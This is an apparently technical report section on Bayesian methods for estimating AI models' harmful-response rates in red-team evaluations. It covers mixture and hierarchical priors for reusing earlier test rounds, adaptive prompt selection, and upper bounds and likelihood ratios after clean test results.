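The historical prior gains weight after 4 harmful responses in 40 because the uniform prior gave that result an even lower probability. The uniform prior treats every count from 0 to 40 as equally likely, so it puts 88% of its probability on five or more harmful responses, including counts such as 20, 30 and 40 that are implausible for a safety-trained model. The historical prior gains weight whenever it gives the observed count a probability above 1 in 41.

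The table shows the final weight on history for several rivals, all from an even start.

| Rival to the history part | Probability of 4 in 40 | Final weight on history |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.01, 0.01), almost no pseudo-counts | 0.14% | 0.96 |
| Beta(1, 0.5), the usual starting prior | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 2.4% | 0.59 |
| Beta(1, 9), mean 10% | 8.6% | 0.29 |
| Beta(2, 18), mean 10% | 11.6% | 0.23 |

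The first row is an instance of Lindley's paradox. An analyst might pick Beta(0.01, 0.01) to assume as little as possible about the new rate. This prior puts nearly all its probability on rates very close to 0 or 1, so it gives almost any mixed result a tiny probability, and the weight moves to history. Ratta and colleagues prove that if the starting weight stays fixed while the rival prior's pseudo-counts shrink toward zero, the final weight on history goes to 1 for any result that includes both outcomes.

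A rival prior centered on higher rates reverses the conclusion. With Beta(2, 18), which is equivalent to 20 tests with a harmful-response rate of 10%, the weight on history falls to 0.23 and the posterior mean is 8.6%. This prior represents the specific possibility that the model has become considerably worse, which the new counts can support. It also adds 20 imaginary tests to the estimate, so the developer needs a reason for them and has to choose them before seeing the new counts. Past version changes are the obvious basis for that choice.

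Ratta and colleagues argue that the starting weight on history is meaningful only in relation to the alternative prior. With Beta(0.01, 0.01) as that prior, a starting weight of 5% would lead to the same updated weight, 0.59, as a starting weight of 50% with the uniform prior. For normally distributed outcomes, they propose asking experts which new result would leave them evenly divided about whether the old data still apply, then calculating the starting weight from that result.

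A red team can use the same question. Suppose the developer decides before testing that three harmful responses in 40 should make the two explanations equally probable. With a uniform rival, the starting weight on history must then be 0.20. Finding four harmful responses would raise that weight to 0.26, and finding none would raise it to 0.74. The developer can defend the choice of three in 40 more easily than an abstract weight.

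### Commensurate priors

With a commensurate prior, the analyst centers the new rate on the old one and estimates how much the two may differ. On the log-odds scale, the new value has a normal distribution around the old value, and the analyst puts a prior on the precision of that distribution (one divided by its variance). Higher precision keeps the new rate closer to the old one. Ohigashi and colleagues class this as the single-source case of a model in which every old data set has its own bias, which the prior shrinks toward zero.

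Chen and colleagues use a two-part prior for the precision. The first part is a narrow spike at 200, where the odds typically change by about 7% between rounds. The second spreads the precision roughly evenly between 0 and 3, where the odds typically change by a factor of 1.8 or more. On fixed tests, the odds typically changed by a factor of 1.7 to 2 between successive models, so most of the prior weight belongs on the second part when the model version is new. The spike would suit a rerun of the same model. With one old round and one new one, there is again only a single difference from which to estimate the precision.

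### What simulations show

Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, simulated 10,000 clinical trials per scenario, each with 50 treated patients, 25 current controls and up to 250 historical controls. The simulations used the mixture prior described above, with a uniform distribution as the second component and equal initial weights on the two components.

In one scenario, the true response rate was 30% among current controls and 15% among old ones, and nobody knew of any difference between the groups. The average final weight on the old data fell from 0.50 with 50 old patients to 0.45 with 250, but the larger group still had more influence because it held so much more information. The false-positive rate rose from 6.6% to 10.0%, against a target of 2.5%. With 250 old patients, the estimated treatment effect was biased by 3.9 percentage points, and its 95% interval contained the true effect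 89% of the time. Full pooling was far worse, with a false-positive rate of 63% and an interval that contained the true effect only 39% of the time.

When the old and current patients were alike, the mixture's mean squared error was lower than that of the new trial alone by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, depending on the number of old patients.

Ratta and colleagues found the same trade-off for normally distributed outcomes, using 50 current controls and historical data worth another 100. Power rose from 60% to 80% when the historical data were exactly right. At intermediate differences between the historical and current controls, the false-positive rate peaked at nearly 17% instead of the intended 5%. Very large differences did less damage if the rival prior was vague enough and its weight suitably chosen, because the method could then detect them.

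The running example behaves the same way. The table gives the coverage of 95% credible intervals for 40 new tests, with the old counts fixed at 12 in 400.

| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New round alone, uniform prior | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Mixture, even start, uniform rival | 87% | 74% | 93% |
| Fixed discount of 0.15 | over 99% | 78% | 16% |
| Full pooling | 60% | about 0% | about 0% |

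The mixture clearly beats the fixed discount only when the rate has risen to 20%, a change that a developer would notice without a statistical model. For a rise from 3% to 5%, a common size of change between versions, the fixed discount is safer. The mixture's failures in that case come almost entirely from rounds with no harmful responses, which happen 13% of the time. Such a round seems consistent with the earlier results, so the weight on history rises to 0.92 and the interval ends just below the true rate of 5%.

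### Agreement for the wrong reason

Matching outcomes do not show that two rounds measured the same thing. Pan compared two sets of earlier patients who both had a recorded response rate of 37%, when the true rate among current controls was 30%. The true rate was also 37% in one set, but in the other it was 30% and the records wrongly listed some patients as responders. The mixture treated the two sets identically because it used only the recorded outcomes.

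In red-teaming, a faulty grader or a change in settings can produce the same ambiguity. The old round may have used easier prompts while the new model has improved, so that the two rates match by coincidence. Pan therefore recommends first deciding whether the old data are usable as they stand, need repair or should be left out, without looking at how well the outcomes agree. The mixture sets how much to borrow only after that decision.

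Correcting for differences between the old and new data can strengthen the case for borrowing as well as weaken it. In the earlier example, most of the apparent conflict came from extra role-play requests. If the analyst applies the mixture separately to each type of request, again starting with equal weights, the weight on the earlier results rises from 0.59 for the combined counts to 0.93 for direct requests and 0.80 for role-play requests. In Pan's version of this problem, comparing like with like reduced the bias from 1.9 points to 0.8 with the largest set of historical patients.

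Chen and colleagues cite simulations in which matching old patients to new ones before using a commensurate prior also reduced bias and improved coverage. They add that matching can't correct for drift in outcomes that the recorded characteristics don't explain, so it doesn't replace a discount.

### The smallest rounds are the worst judges

Like the conflict check, these methods work worst when the new round is small, which is when a developer most needs the old results. Suppose the true rate has risen from 3% to 10%. In 63% of rounds of 40 tests, four or fewer responses would be harmful, and the weight on history would rise above its starting value of one half. With 40 harmful responses in 400 tests, the weight would fall to 0.006, but a round that large would give a good estimate without the old results.

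Even 400 tests are too few to detect a moderate change. If 20 of them produced harmful responses, a rate of 5%, the weight on history would rise to 0.91. Yet at that sample size, a drift of two percentage points is enough for full pooling to increase the average error.

Ohigashi and colleagues give an extreme case from medicine, a trial with six current control patients, one of whom responded, and eight earlier studies with 513 patients in total. When they used a power prior to estimate a separate discount for each earlier study, all eight discounts stayed close to 0.5, the center of their prior. Other methods singled out one study with an unusually low response rate, chiefly because it differed from the other seven. Across eight methods, the amount borrowed ranged from the equivalent of 27 patients to 269. The estimated treatment effects were broadly similar, so they alone would not show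 how much the methods differed in the weight they gave the old data.

With so little information in the new round, the prior for the discount largely determines the answer, and a uniform prior assumes more than it appears to. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, proved that for normally distributed data, any prior for the discount is equivalent to a prior for the variance between rounds in a hierarchical model. Under that equivalence, a uniform prior for the running example's 400 old tests implies that the typical drift is equally likely to be above or below 0.85 percentage points and has only a 15% chance of exceeding 2 points, which is roughly the upper end of what version changes have produced at this harmful-response rate.

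An analyst who takes those version changes seriously might choose a Beta(3, 17) prior for the discount, which has a mean of 0.15. After 4 harmful responses in 40 tests, the mean discount is 0.14, so the new counts have barely changed it. The mean harmful-response rate is about 7%, close to the 6.7% from a fixed discount of 0.15. Estimating how much rates vary requires more rounds or more harm categories, analyzed together in a hierarchical model.

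## Hierarchical models and other uses of earlier results

A hierarchical model gives each harm category its own harmful-response rate but assumes that all the rates come from a shared distribution, whose center and spread it estimates from the results for many categories at once. This leads to partial pooling, in which the estimate for a category with few tests depends more on the other categories' results, while the estimate for a category with many tests depends mostly on its own counts.

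### Partial pooling with counts

In the simplest version, the shared distribution is Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ)). The center μ is the average rate across categories, and κ is larger when the categories are more alike. A category with x harmful responses in n tests then has a posterior mean of

(κμ + x) / (κ + n).

The other categories in effect supply κ pseudo-counts. This is the beta-binomial model for overdispersed prompts, with categories in place of prompts. The analyst can choose the μ and κ that make all the counts most probable, or put priors on both and average over their possible values.

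Suppose three categories have 400 tests each, with 2, 4 and 6 harmful responses, and a fourth has 20 tests with 4 harmful responses. The best fit has a center of about 4% and a κ of about 17.

| Harmful responses | Observed rate | Best fit, κ = 17 | Stronger pooling, κ = 83 | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 400 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 4 in 400 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 6 in 400 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
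| 4 in 20 | 20.0% | 12.6% | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The estimates for the three safe categories barely change, because 17 pseudo-counts are few compared with 400 tests. In the fourth category, the same 17 pseudo-counts make up nearly half the total and lower the estimate from 20% to 12.6%. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 25%, whereas the Wilson interval from the category's own 20 tests runs from 8% to 42%. If the true rate is 20%, pooling has made the estimate less accurate while narrowing its interval.

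Four categories also provide little information about the spread. With a κ of 83 and a center of 2.4%, the counts are still half as probable as under the best fit, but the estimate for the fourth category is less than half the best-fit estimate.

More safe categories can make the problem worse. With 15 of them (the same three counts repeated five times), the best fit would have no spread. The bad category's estimate would fall to 1.1%, even though at that rate four or more harmful responses in 20 tests would happen less than once in 10,000 rounds. A beta distribution poorly describes a tight cluster with one distant exception, and here the best fit matches the cluster rather than the exception.

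Partial pooling lowers the average error across categories when the shared distribution fits. But a red team cares most about its worst category, and pooling distorts that category's estimate more than any other if it also has few tests.

### Protecting the bad category

One remedy is to pool only related categories. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for capability tests. Its model pools Python with C++ because both are coding, but keeps coding separate from law on the grounds that failures in one reveal little about the other. Each group has its own center and number of pseudo-counts. The paper uses a range of priors for both quantities, as in Walley's model, and reports the resulting range of estimates.

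Harm categories are harder to group. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the rates for violence, graphic violence and threatening harassment all rose sharply while the rate for sexual content fell, so the three violent categories might form one group. The developer should fix the groups before seeing the new results, because otherwise it could lower the estimate for a category with a high rate by grouping it with safe ones.

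Another remedy is to apply the mixture prior across categories, which gives the shared distribution heavy tails and so allows for occasional extreme categories. Suppose 90% of categories come from Beta(3, 297), which is centered on 1%, and 10% come from a uniform distribution. After 4 harmful responses in 20 tests, the probability that a category came from the uniform distribution rises from 10% to 97%, and its estimated rate is 22%. For a category with 4 harmful responses in 400 tests, the estimate stays at 1%.

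Heavy tails reduce the pull toward the other results only when a result is extreme enough to stand out from them. With 1 harmful response in 20 tests, the estimate would be 1.5%, although the true rate could easily be 5% or 10%.

The developer should therefore publish the unpooled estimate beside the pooled one, with intervals for both. Readers can then see that pooling with the other categories lowered the estimate from 20% to 12.6%. If the two estimates lead to different decisions, the category needs more tests.

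### Separate terms for separate causes

A logistic version of the model works with log-odds and can include several causes of variation. For a given harm category, model version and prompt set,

log-odds of a harmful response = overall average + category + version + prompt set + category × version + category × prompt set + version × prompt set.

Each term after the average has a normal distribution centered on zero, with its own spread. The version term moves all categories together. The category × version term covers changes in one category alone, such as the rise in harmful responses about illegal substances in Fable 5.1. The terms with prompt sets account in the same way for harder or easier prompts.

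A Dirichlet prior with a discount combines these causes into one number. Suppose the log-odds typically change between rounds by 0.3 from a version shift common to all categories, by 0.4 from a change in the category alone, and by 0.5 from new prompts. If the causes are independent, the typical total change is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25), or 0.71. At a rate of 3%, the 400 old tests in the running example then count as about 58 new ones.

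If the developer reuses the same prompts, the last cause disappears and the old tests count as about 101 tests. If results from the other categories also give a precise estimate of the common shift, the analyst can correct for it, and the old tests count as about 139. A hierarchical model makes these adjustments automatically, but only if the data separate the causes. A developer that changes the model and the prompts together every time must therefore also run an old version on new prompts.

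Separate Dirichlets also treat the categories as unrelated. If the rate for violence triples, the estimate for graphic violence stays the same until that category is tested again. In a logistic model, the analyst can let the two categories' terms be correlated, so that a rise in one category's rate raises the estimate for the other.

Estimating such correlations takes results from many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked the models in nearly the same order. Scores on both were negatively correlated with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which are higher for models that answer harmless requests. A developer with four or five versions of its own model could not estimate these relationships reliably.

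To fit the logistic model, software has to draw thousands of samples from the posterior, and the analyst has to check that the sampling worked.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software for hierarchical models. It describes evaluation data as nested, with repeated answers grouped by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain. In its model for comparing two AI systems, each system's log-odds of success vary around an overall average, each domain's log-odds vary around its system's value, and each subdomain's vary around its domain's value.

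They demonstrated the hierarchical model on capability tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there were over five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two domains' rates. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and the hierarchical model gave much the same differences as ordinary t-tests.

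Their second dataset had 11,650 runs of four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten runs per task in each setting. On most tasks, models either always succeeded or always failed, so a beta-binomial version of the statistical model predicted the results better than a binomial one. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty, and o1's on all but the hard tasks.

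Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, but none of these demonstrations checks its estimates against a known answer. Three of the four coding and reasoning benchmarks had at least 1,000 questions each, and pooling hardly matters with that many questions.

HiBayES's priors need changing before a red team uses them. For most of the spreads, HiBayES uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which implies that the odds in different domains typically differ by about 10% or less. But the odds of success in reasoning were almost six times those in coding, and overriding such a prior would take thousands of answers. The prior for the overall average also puts most of its probability between 10% and 90%, far above typical harmful-response rates. With these priors, the category with 4 harmful responses in 20 tests would have an estimated rate below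 2%. With small samples, the prior on the spread largely determines the result, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call HiBayES's priors non-informative.

The framework's rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky with small samples. Two results count as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. With no harmful responses in 40 tests, the interval runs from 0% to 7% and contains the earlier round's whole interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. The rates would therefore count as equivalent, even though 40 tests are too few to tell them apart.

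Luettgau and colleagues suggest two ideas for future work: storing posteriors to use as priors in later evaluations, and using one model's results to predict those of another model by the same developer.

### Using history only to predict

In a hierarchical model, the estimate depends directly on earlier results, so a wrong assumption about them biases the estimate. Other methods use earlier results to predict how a new model will respond to each prompt and to choose which prompts to run, then correct the predictions with new observations.

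*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) starts from a table showing which questions earlier models answered correctly. It fits a factor model, which gives each model a short list of numbers representing its abilities and each question a list representing the abilities it requires. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products gives the log-odds of a correct answer. As a new model answers questions, the method updates that model's numbers and the predictions for the remaining questions.

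It mostly picks questions whose outcome is uncertain or whose answer would improve the predictions. It chooses a small share uniformly at random, so every question has some chance of selection.

For red-teaming, let N be the number of prompts in a fixed set, pⱼ the predicted probability of a harmful response to prompt j, and qⱼ the probability of picking that prompt. Let zⱼ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Each test then gives the estimate

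average of all predictions + (zⱼ − pⱼ) / (N qⱼ),

and the final estimate is the average over all the tests.

### Why a bad prediction costs precision

The second term corrects the predictions. Prompt j is drawn with probability qⱼ, so it contributes qⱼ × (zⱼ − pⱼ)/(N qⱼ) = (zⱼ − pⱼ)/N to the expected correction. The sum over all N prompts is the true harmful-response rate minus the average prediction. Adding the average prediction gives exactly the true rate, however bad the predictions were.

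The argument requires that the predictions and selection probabilities are fixed before each response arrives, that every prompt has some chance of selection, and that the same prompt can be selected more than once. When Wu and colleagues excluded prompts they had already used but kept the same formula, the estimate became biased and coverage fell substantially at larger budgets.

Bad predictions make the correction more variable. Suppose a set has 1,000 prompts, 100 of which looked risky in tests of earlier models. The predicted harmful-response rate is 28% for the risky prompts and zero for the rest, and the testers take half their tests from each group. The table compares a new model that has the old weaknesses with one that is weak on different prompts. Both have a true harmful-response rate of 3%.

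| | Same weaknesses | Weaknesses moved |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to the 100 risky prompts | 28 | 10 |
| Harmful responses to the other 900 | 2 | 20 |
| Average prediction | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Expected correction | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| 100 targeted tests are as precise as | 381 random tests | 76 random tests |
| 100 uniform tests with the same predictions | 131 random tests | 90 random tests |

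When the weaknesses have moved, the risky group lowers the estimate by 1.8 points and the other group raises it by 2.0. The expected result is still 3%, but the targeted tests give a less precise estimate than picking prompts at random and ignoring earlier results. Adding 1,000 old responses as pseudo-counts could have shifted the estimate itself.

### The reported savings

Wu and colleagues tested the method on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using results from the older half as history for the newer half. On two sets of capability questions, the method needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as random sampling to reach the same precision. The best of several simpler methods needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as this method.

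The number of questions saved depended on how well the historical results predicted the new model's results. Each question replaced 2.6 random ones for the quarter of models with the worst predictions, and 5.4 for the quarter with the best. When only 0.1% of the historical results were available, or about two answers per question, the advantage over simpler methods was small. Few developers have thousands of earlier models, so this case may be closer to a typical red-team archive.

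Coverage stayed close to 95%, even for the newest models, and fell short by less than one percentage point with the smallest samples, which had 240 to 300 questions. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so coverage approaches 95% as the number of tests grows. Wu and colleagues also considered an interval with a guarantee at any sample size, but at 1,200 questions it would extend 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

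These were capability questions, and rare harmful responses are a harder case. In the example where the weaknesses moved, 100 targeted tests have a 33% chance of finding none of the 20 harmful responses outside the risky group. When that happens, the estimate is about 1%, and its interval, roughly 0.1% to 1.9%, almost always misses the true rate of 3%. The estimate is still unbiased because rounds that do find some of the 20 give higher values, but a developer sees only one round. The textbook interval fails in the same way when the tests find no harmful responses.

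The method also estimates the rate only for the fixed set of prompts, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Wu and colleagues' interval is valid only if the testers decide the number of tests in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same kind of predictions to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. Testers can check the interval after every response and stop whenever it is narrow enough.

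Their simpler version works like a series of bets. For each candidate rate m, the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and bets that m is wrong. After each response, the stake is multiplied by

1 + λ × (estimate from this test − m),

where the estimate is the corrected one described above and λ is the size and direction of the bet. If m is the true rate, the estimate equals m on average, so the stake does not grow on average. A theorem by Jean Ville then shows that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst rejects every candidate whose stake reaches 20 and keeps the rest.

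This argument holds even when the predictions are bad, because the correction still makes the estimate right on average. Bad predictions do make the estimates noisier, so the stakes against wrong candidates grow more slowly and the testers need more responses.

Suppose the testers pick prompts uniformly, predict zero everywhere and see no harmful responses. With the largest bet that Hsu and Shekhar's condition allows, each harmless response multiplies the stake against a rate of 10% by 1.053, so rejecting that rate takes 59 tests. If the number of tests were fixed in advance, the zero-failure bound would need only 29. The bets must be even smaller if some prompts are very unlikely to be selected, which limits how far the testers can target risky prompts.

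Hsu and Shekhar's other version uses likelihood ratios. Its interval narrowed faster in most cases when they gave it the true probabilities, but bad predictions slowed it more. They also compared rules for choosing questions on simulated sets of 500, and none was always best. Uniform sampling combined with the betting method was competitive in all five simulations that used historical predictions.

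One simulation resembled red-teaming, with a failure rate of about 1.4%, but it gave the method the true probabilities. The target intervals were also 5 to 15 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 4%. The practical version checks only a grid of candidate rates, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this does not guarantee coverage in general.

### Tests on safety data

Two studies used earlier models' answers to shorten safety benchmarks. Both relied on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes strong test takers from weak ones. In a safety benchmark, a difficult prompt is one that even fairly safe models answer harmfully.

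*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applied item response theory to six benchmarks, aiming for a rank correlation above 0.9 with the full benchmark. Where this was attainable, choosing prompts adaptively for each model cut the number needed by at least 80%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, on several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. If that error comes from sampling alone, it would take about 15 to 23 random prompts to match the ten adaptive ones.

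Neither result shows that a developer can estimate a rare harmful-response rate with so few tests. Spagliardi and colleagues measured whether models were ranked in the right order, but the estimated rates can be badly wrong even when the ranking is correct. To build fixed short tests, they also dropped prompts on which the earlier models all behaved alike, so these tests would miss a new model's harmful response to a prompt that every earlier model refused. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say future models will need fresh calibration.

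*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful responses to given requests. It samples responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each one by how likely the real model is to produce it, relative to the unsafe one. This took 5% of the samples that ordinary repeated sampling would need. The estimate applies to the given requests, so the developer still has to choose requests that represent the harm category.

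## What a clean result proves, and what borrowed counts add to it

Developers estimate a harm category's rate to decide whether to claim that it is below some threshold, which can be very low. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a standard safety benchmark, gives its top grade, "Excellent", only to models with about 0.1% violating responses or fewer. At such rates, most rounds contain no harmful responses, so developers have to base the claim on a clean result.

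### The bound after a clean round

With a uniform prior on harmful or not, n tests without a failure give the posterior Beta(1, n + 1). The probability that the rate is above u is then (1 − u)^(n + 1). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper bound, a more exact relative of the rule of three:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.8% |
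| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% |

Claiming a harmful-response rate under 0.1% requires 2,994 clean tests. One harmful response raises the requirement to about 4,740 tests, and two raise it to about 6,290. If the prior gives each of the two outcomes a pseudo-count of one half instead of one, about 1,920 clean tests are enough, so the developer should choose the prior before testing.

Many safe models will fail to meet this standard. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,994 tests without a harmful response.

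*AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the MLCommons benchmark, applies the 0.1% threshold to the raw percentage, both overall and in each harm category. The official test has roughly 12,000 prompts per language in 12 categories, or about 1,000 per category if evenly spread. A clean result on 1,000 prompts gets the top grade, but the upper bound on the harmful-response rate is still 0.3%. The paper identifies grading errors as the largest source of uncertainty. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful responses, the bound from 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

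### Meeting the threshold with old tests

Suppose an older model passed 2,900 tests without a harmful response, and the new model has passed 100. The table shows the bound at several discounts.

| Discount | Tests counted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.9% |
| 0.15 | 535 | 0.56% |
| 0.5 | 1,550 | 0.19% |
| 0.9 | 2,710 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.0998% |

Full pooling supports the claim that the rate is under 0.1%, while the new tests alone support only a bound of 2.9%. The old tests alone give a bound of 0.103%, so nearly all the support comes from tests of a model that the developer is no longer releasing. A failure in the new tests would still have blocked the claim, but these tests are a weak check. A new model with a harmful-response rate of 1%, ten times the threshold, would pass all 100 of them 37% of the time.

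The claim fails at any discount factor below 0.998. Very low rates justify a higher factor, but not one that high. If the rate is about 0.03% and the odds typically double or halve between versions, the formula for a fixed discount factor gives about 0.7. The bound is then 0.14%, still above the threshold. The formula also requires a value for the rate, which can't be obtained from a clean archive.

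### When the new model is surely better

Using the old model's posterior as the new model's prior can be too optimistic, even if the new model is certain to be safer. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, so a developer can't assume that reusing the posterior is cautious just because the new model is an improvement.

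The analysis uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case among all beliefs that fit what the assessor knows. Before any new tests, the worst case is that the two systems have equal failure rates, so the old system's posterior is a cautious prior for the new one. It stops being cautious after clean tests of the new system, because an ordinary update quickly rules out the high rates in that posterior. If the old system's rate was high, the new one may have improved only to a middling rate, which clean tests rule out much more slowly. The old posterior gives this possibility too little weight.

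In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of 0.1%. After 10,000 clean tests of the new system, the ordinary update gives a mean of 0.008%, and the worst case is 0.014%. After 100,000, the figures are 0.0009% and 0.0026%. Both fall with more clean tests, but the worst case goes from about 1.7 to about 2.9 times the ordinary estimate.

With only 100 new tests, the two figures would be close, and the bigger danger is that the new model is worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) allows for that danger in an example about a self-driving car, where the assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no more dangerous than winter ones. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer scenarios. Additional winter driving adds less and less,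 because doubts about the comparison limit what winter results can show about summer. The car stays the same in this example, whereas a new model version changes the system under test.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound doesn't show how strongly a clean result favors one rate over another. Bandana Kaur measures this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at a higher rate h divided by its probability at a lower rate l. For n clean tests, the ratio is

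[ (1 − h) / (1 − l) ]^n.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and compares harmful-response rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean result would occur with probability 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, and the ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77. Someone who started with even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance.

One harmful response in the 520 would be stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio of 1.54 would raise the chance that the higher rate is correct from 50% to 61%.

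The balance depends on the rate. When harm is rare and l is half of h, a clean result has a ratio of about e^(−nh/2), and a single failure has twice that. The two are equally strong in opposite directions when their product is 1, so 2e^(−nh) = 1 and

h = ln 2 / n ≈ 0.69/n.

For 520 prompts, this crossing rate is 0.133%. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when h is below that rate, and Kaur calls the clean result the stronger evidence when h is above it.

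That description can mislead when the rates are high. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no failures favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure also favors the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average. A single failure counts against the model only when h is below twice the crossing rate (about 0.27%).

The table gives the number of clean tests that Kaur calculates for shifting the odds toward the lower rate.

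| Shift in the odds | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

For the rarest harms, Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence, and developers must get it another way. One option is to use tests that better separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then favors safety by 9 to 1, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts do in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers send, because they choose each prompt based on the last response. To estimate the 90% figure, they have to run the campaign against a model known to be unsafe.

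### Clean results from related prompts

The upper bound and the likelihood ratio both come from multiplying one factor per test, which is correct only if the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean tests were 300 prompts run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt. At a harmful-response rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no harmful responses would then be 42% under the beta-binomial model, compared with 5% for independent tests. The upper bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

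Dividing 3,000 by the design effect gives a bound of 0.55%, which is too pessimistic here, so Kaur recommends modeling the dependence directly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

### Old results as prior odds

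Kaur's rule multiplies the prior odds on the higher rate by the likelihood ratio, so earlier results can enter through the prior odds. When comparing a rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, the 2,900 old clean tests give a likelihood ratio of 0.23 and the 100 new ones give 0.95. If the old results apply fully to the new model, prior odds of 1 fall to 0.22, as they would after 3,000 clean tests of the new model.

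Kaur's point about small clean rounds therefore still holds. The 100 new tests contribute a factor of 0.95 whatever the archive contains. But each old test that fully applies replaces a new one, so the number of new tests required can be much lower.

This saving depends on how sure the developer is that the old results apply. Suppose there is a probability w that the new model has the same rate as the old one, and otherwise the two rates are equally likely. Even an unlimited number of clean old tests can then reduce the odds on the higher rate only from 1 to

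(1 − w) / (1 + w).

The limit is 1 to 3 if w is 0.5 and 1 to 19 if w is 0.9. To reach 1 to 100 from old tests alone, the developer would have to be 98% sure that the rate had not changed. That would take evidence about the change between versions, which more tests of the old model can't provide.

### Unequal costs

The odds a developer should require depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. In Kaur's analysis, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L.

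A 95% standard is equivalent to setting L at 19, because the odds of 95% to 5% are 19 to 1. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, the probability that the rate exceeds the threshold has to be below 1%. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% then takes about 4,600 clean tests instead of 3,000.

Underestimating harm is usually worse than overestimating it, which is a reason to let earlier results raise the upper bound but not lower it. A developer could do this by calculating the bound from the current tests alone and from the current and earlier tests pooled, then using the higher one. Suppose the new model passed all 1,000 of its tests, which gives a bound of 0.30%. If the old model had 5 harmful responses in 1,000 tests, pooling raises the bound to about 0.5%, and the developer uses that figure. If the old model had only 1 in 1,000, pooling lowers the bound to 0.24% despite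 the failure, so the developer stays with 0.30%.

This rule resembles the worst-case approach that Salako (2025) develops in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, where the assessor considers a collection of analyses and relies on the least favorable result.

One-sided borrowing, which reports the higher of the current and pooled rates, biases the estimate upward. Suppose the true rate is 5% in both rounds, with 400 old tests and 40 new ones. The current and pooled rates are each 5% on average, but the higher of the two is about 6.3% on average. The bias also varies with the number of tests, so it can change which category looks worst. A developer who overestimates harm may also train the model to refuse harmless requests.

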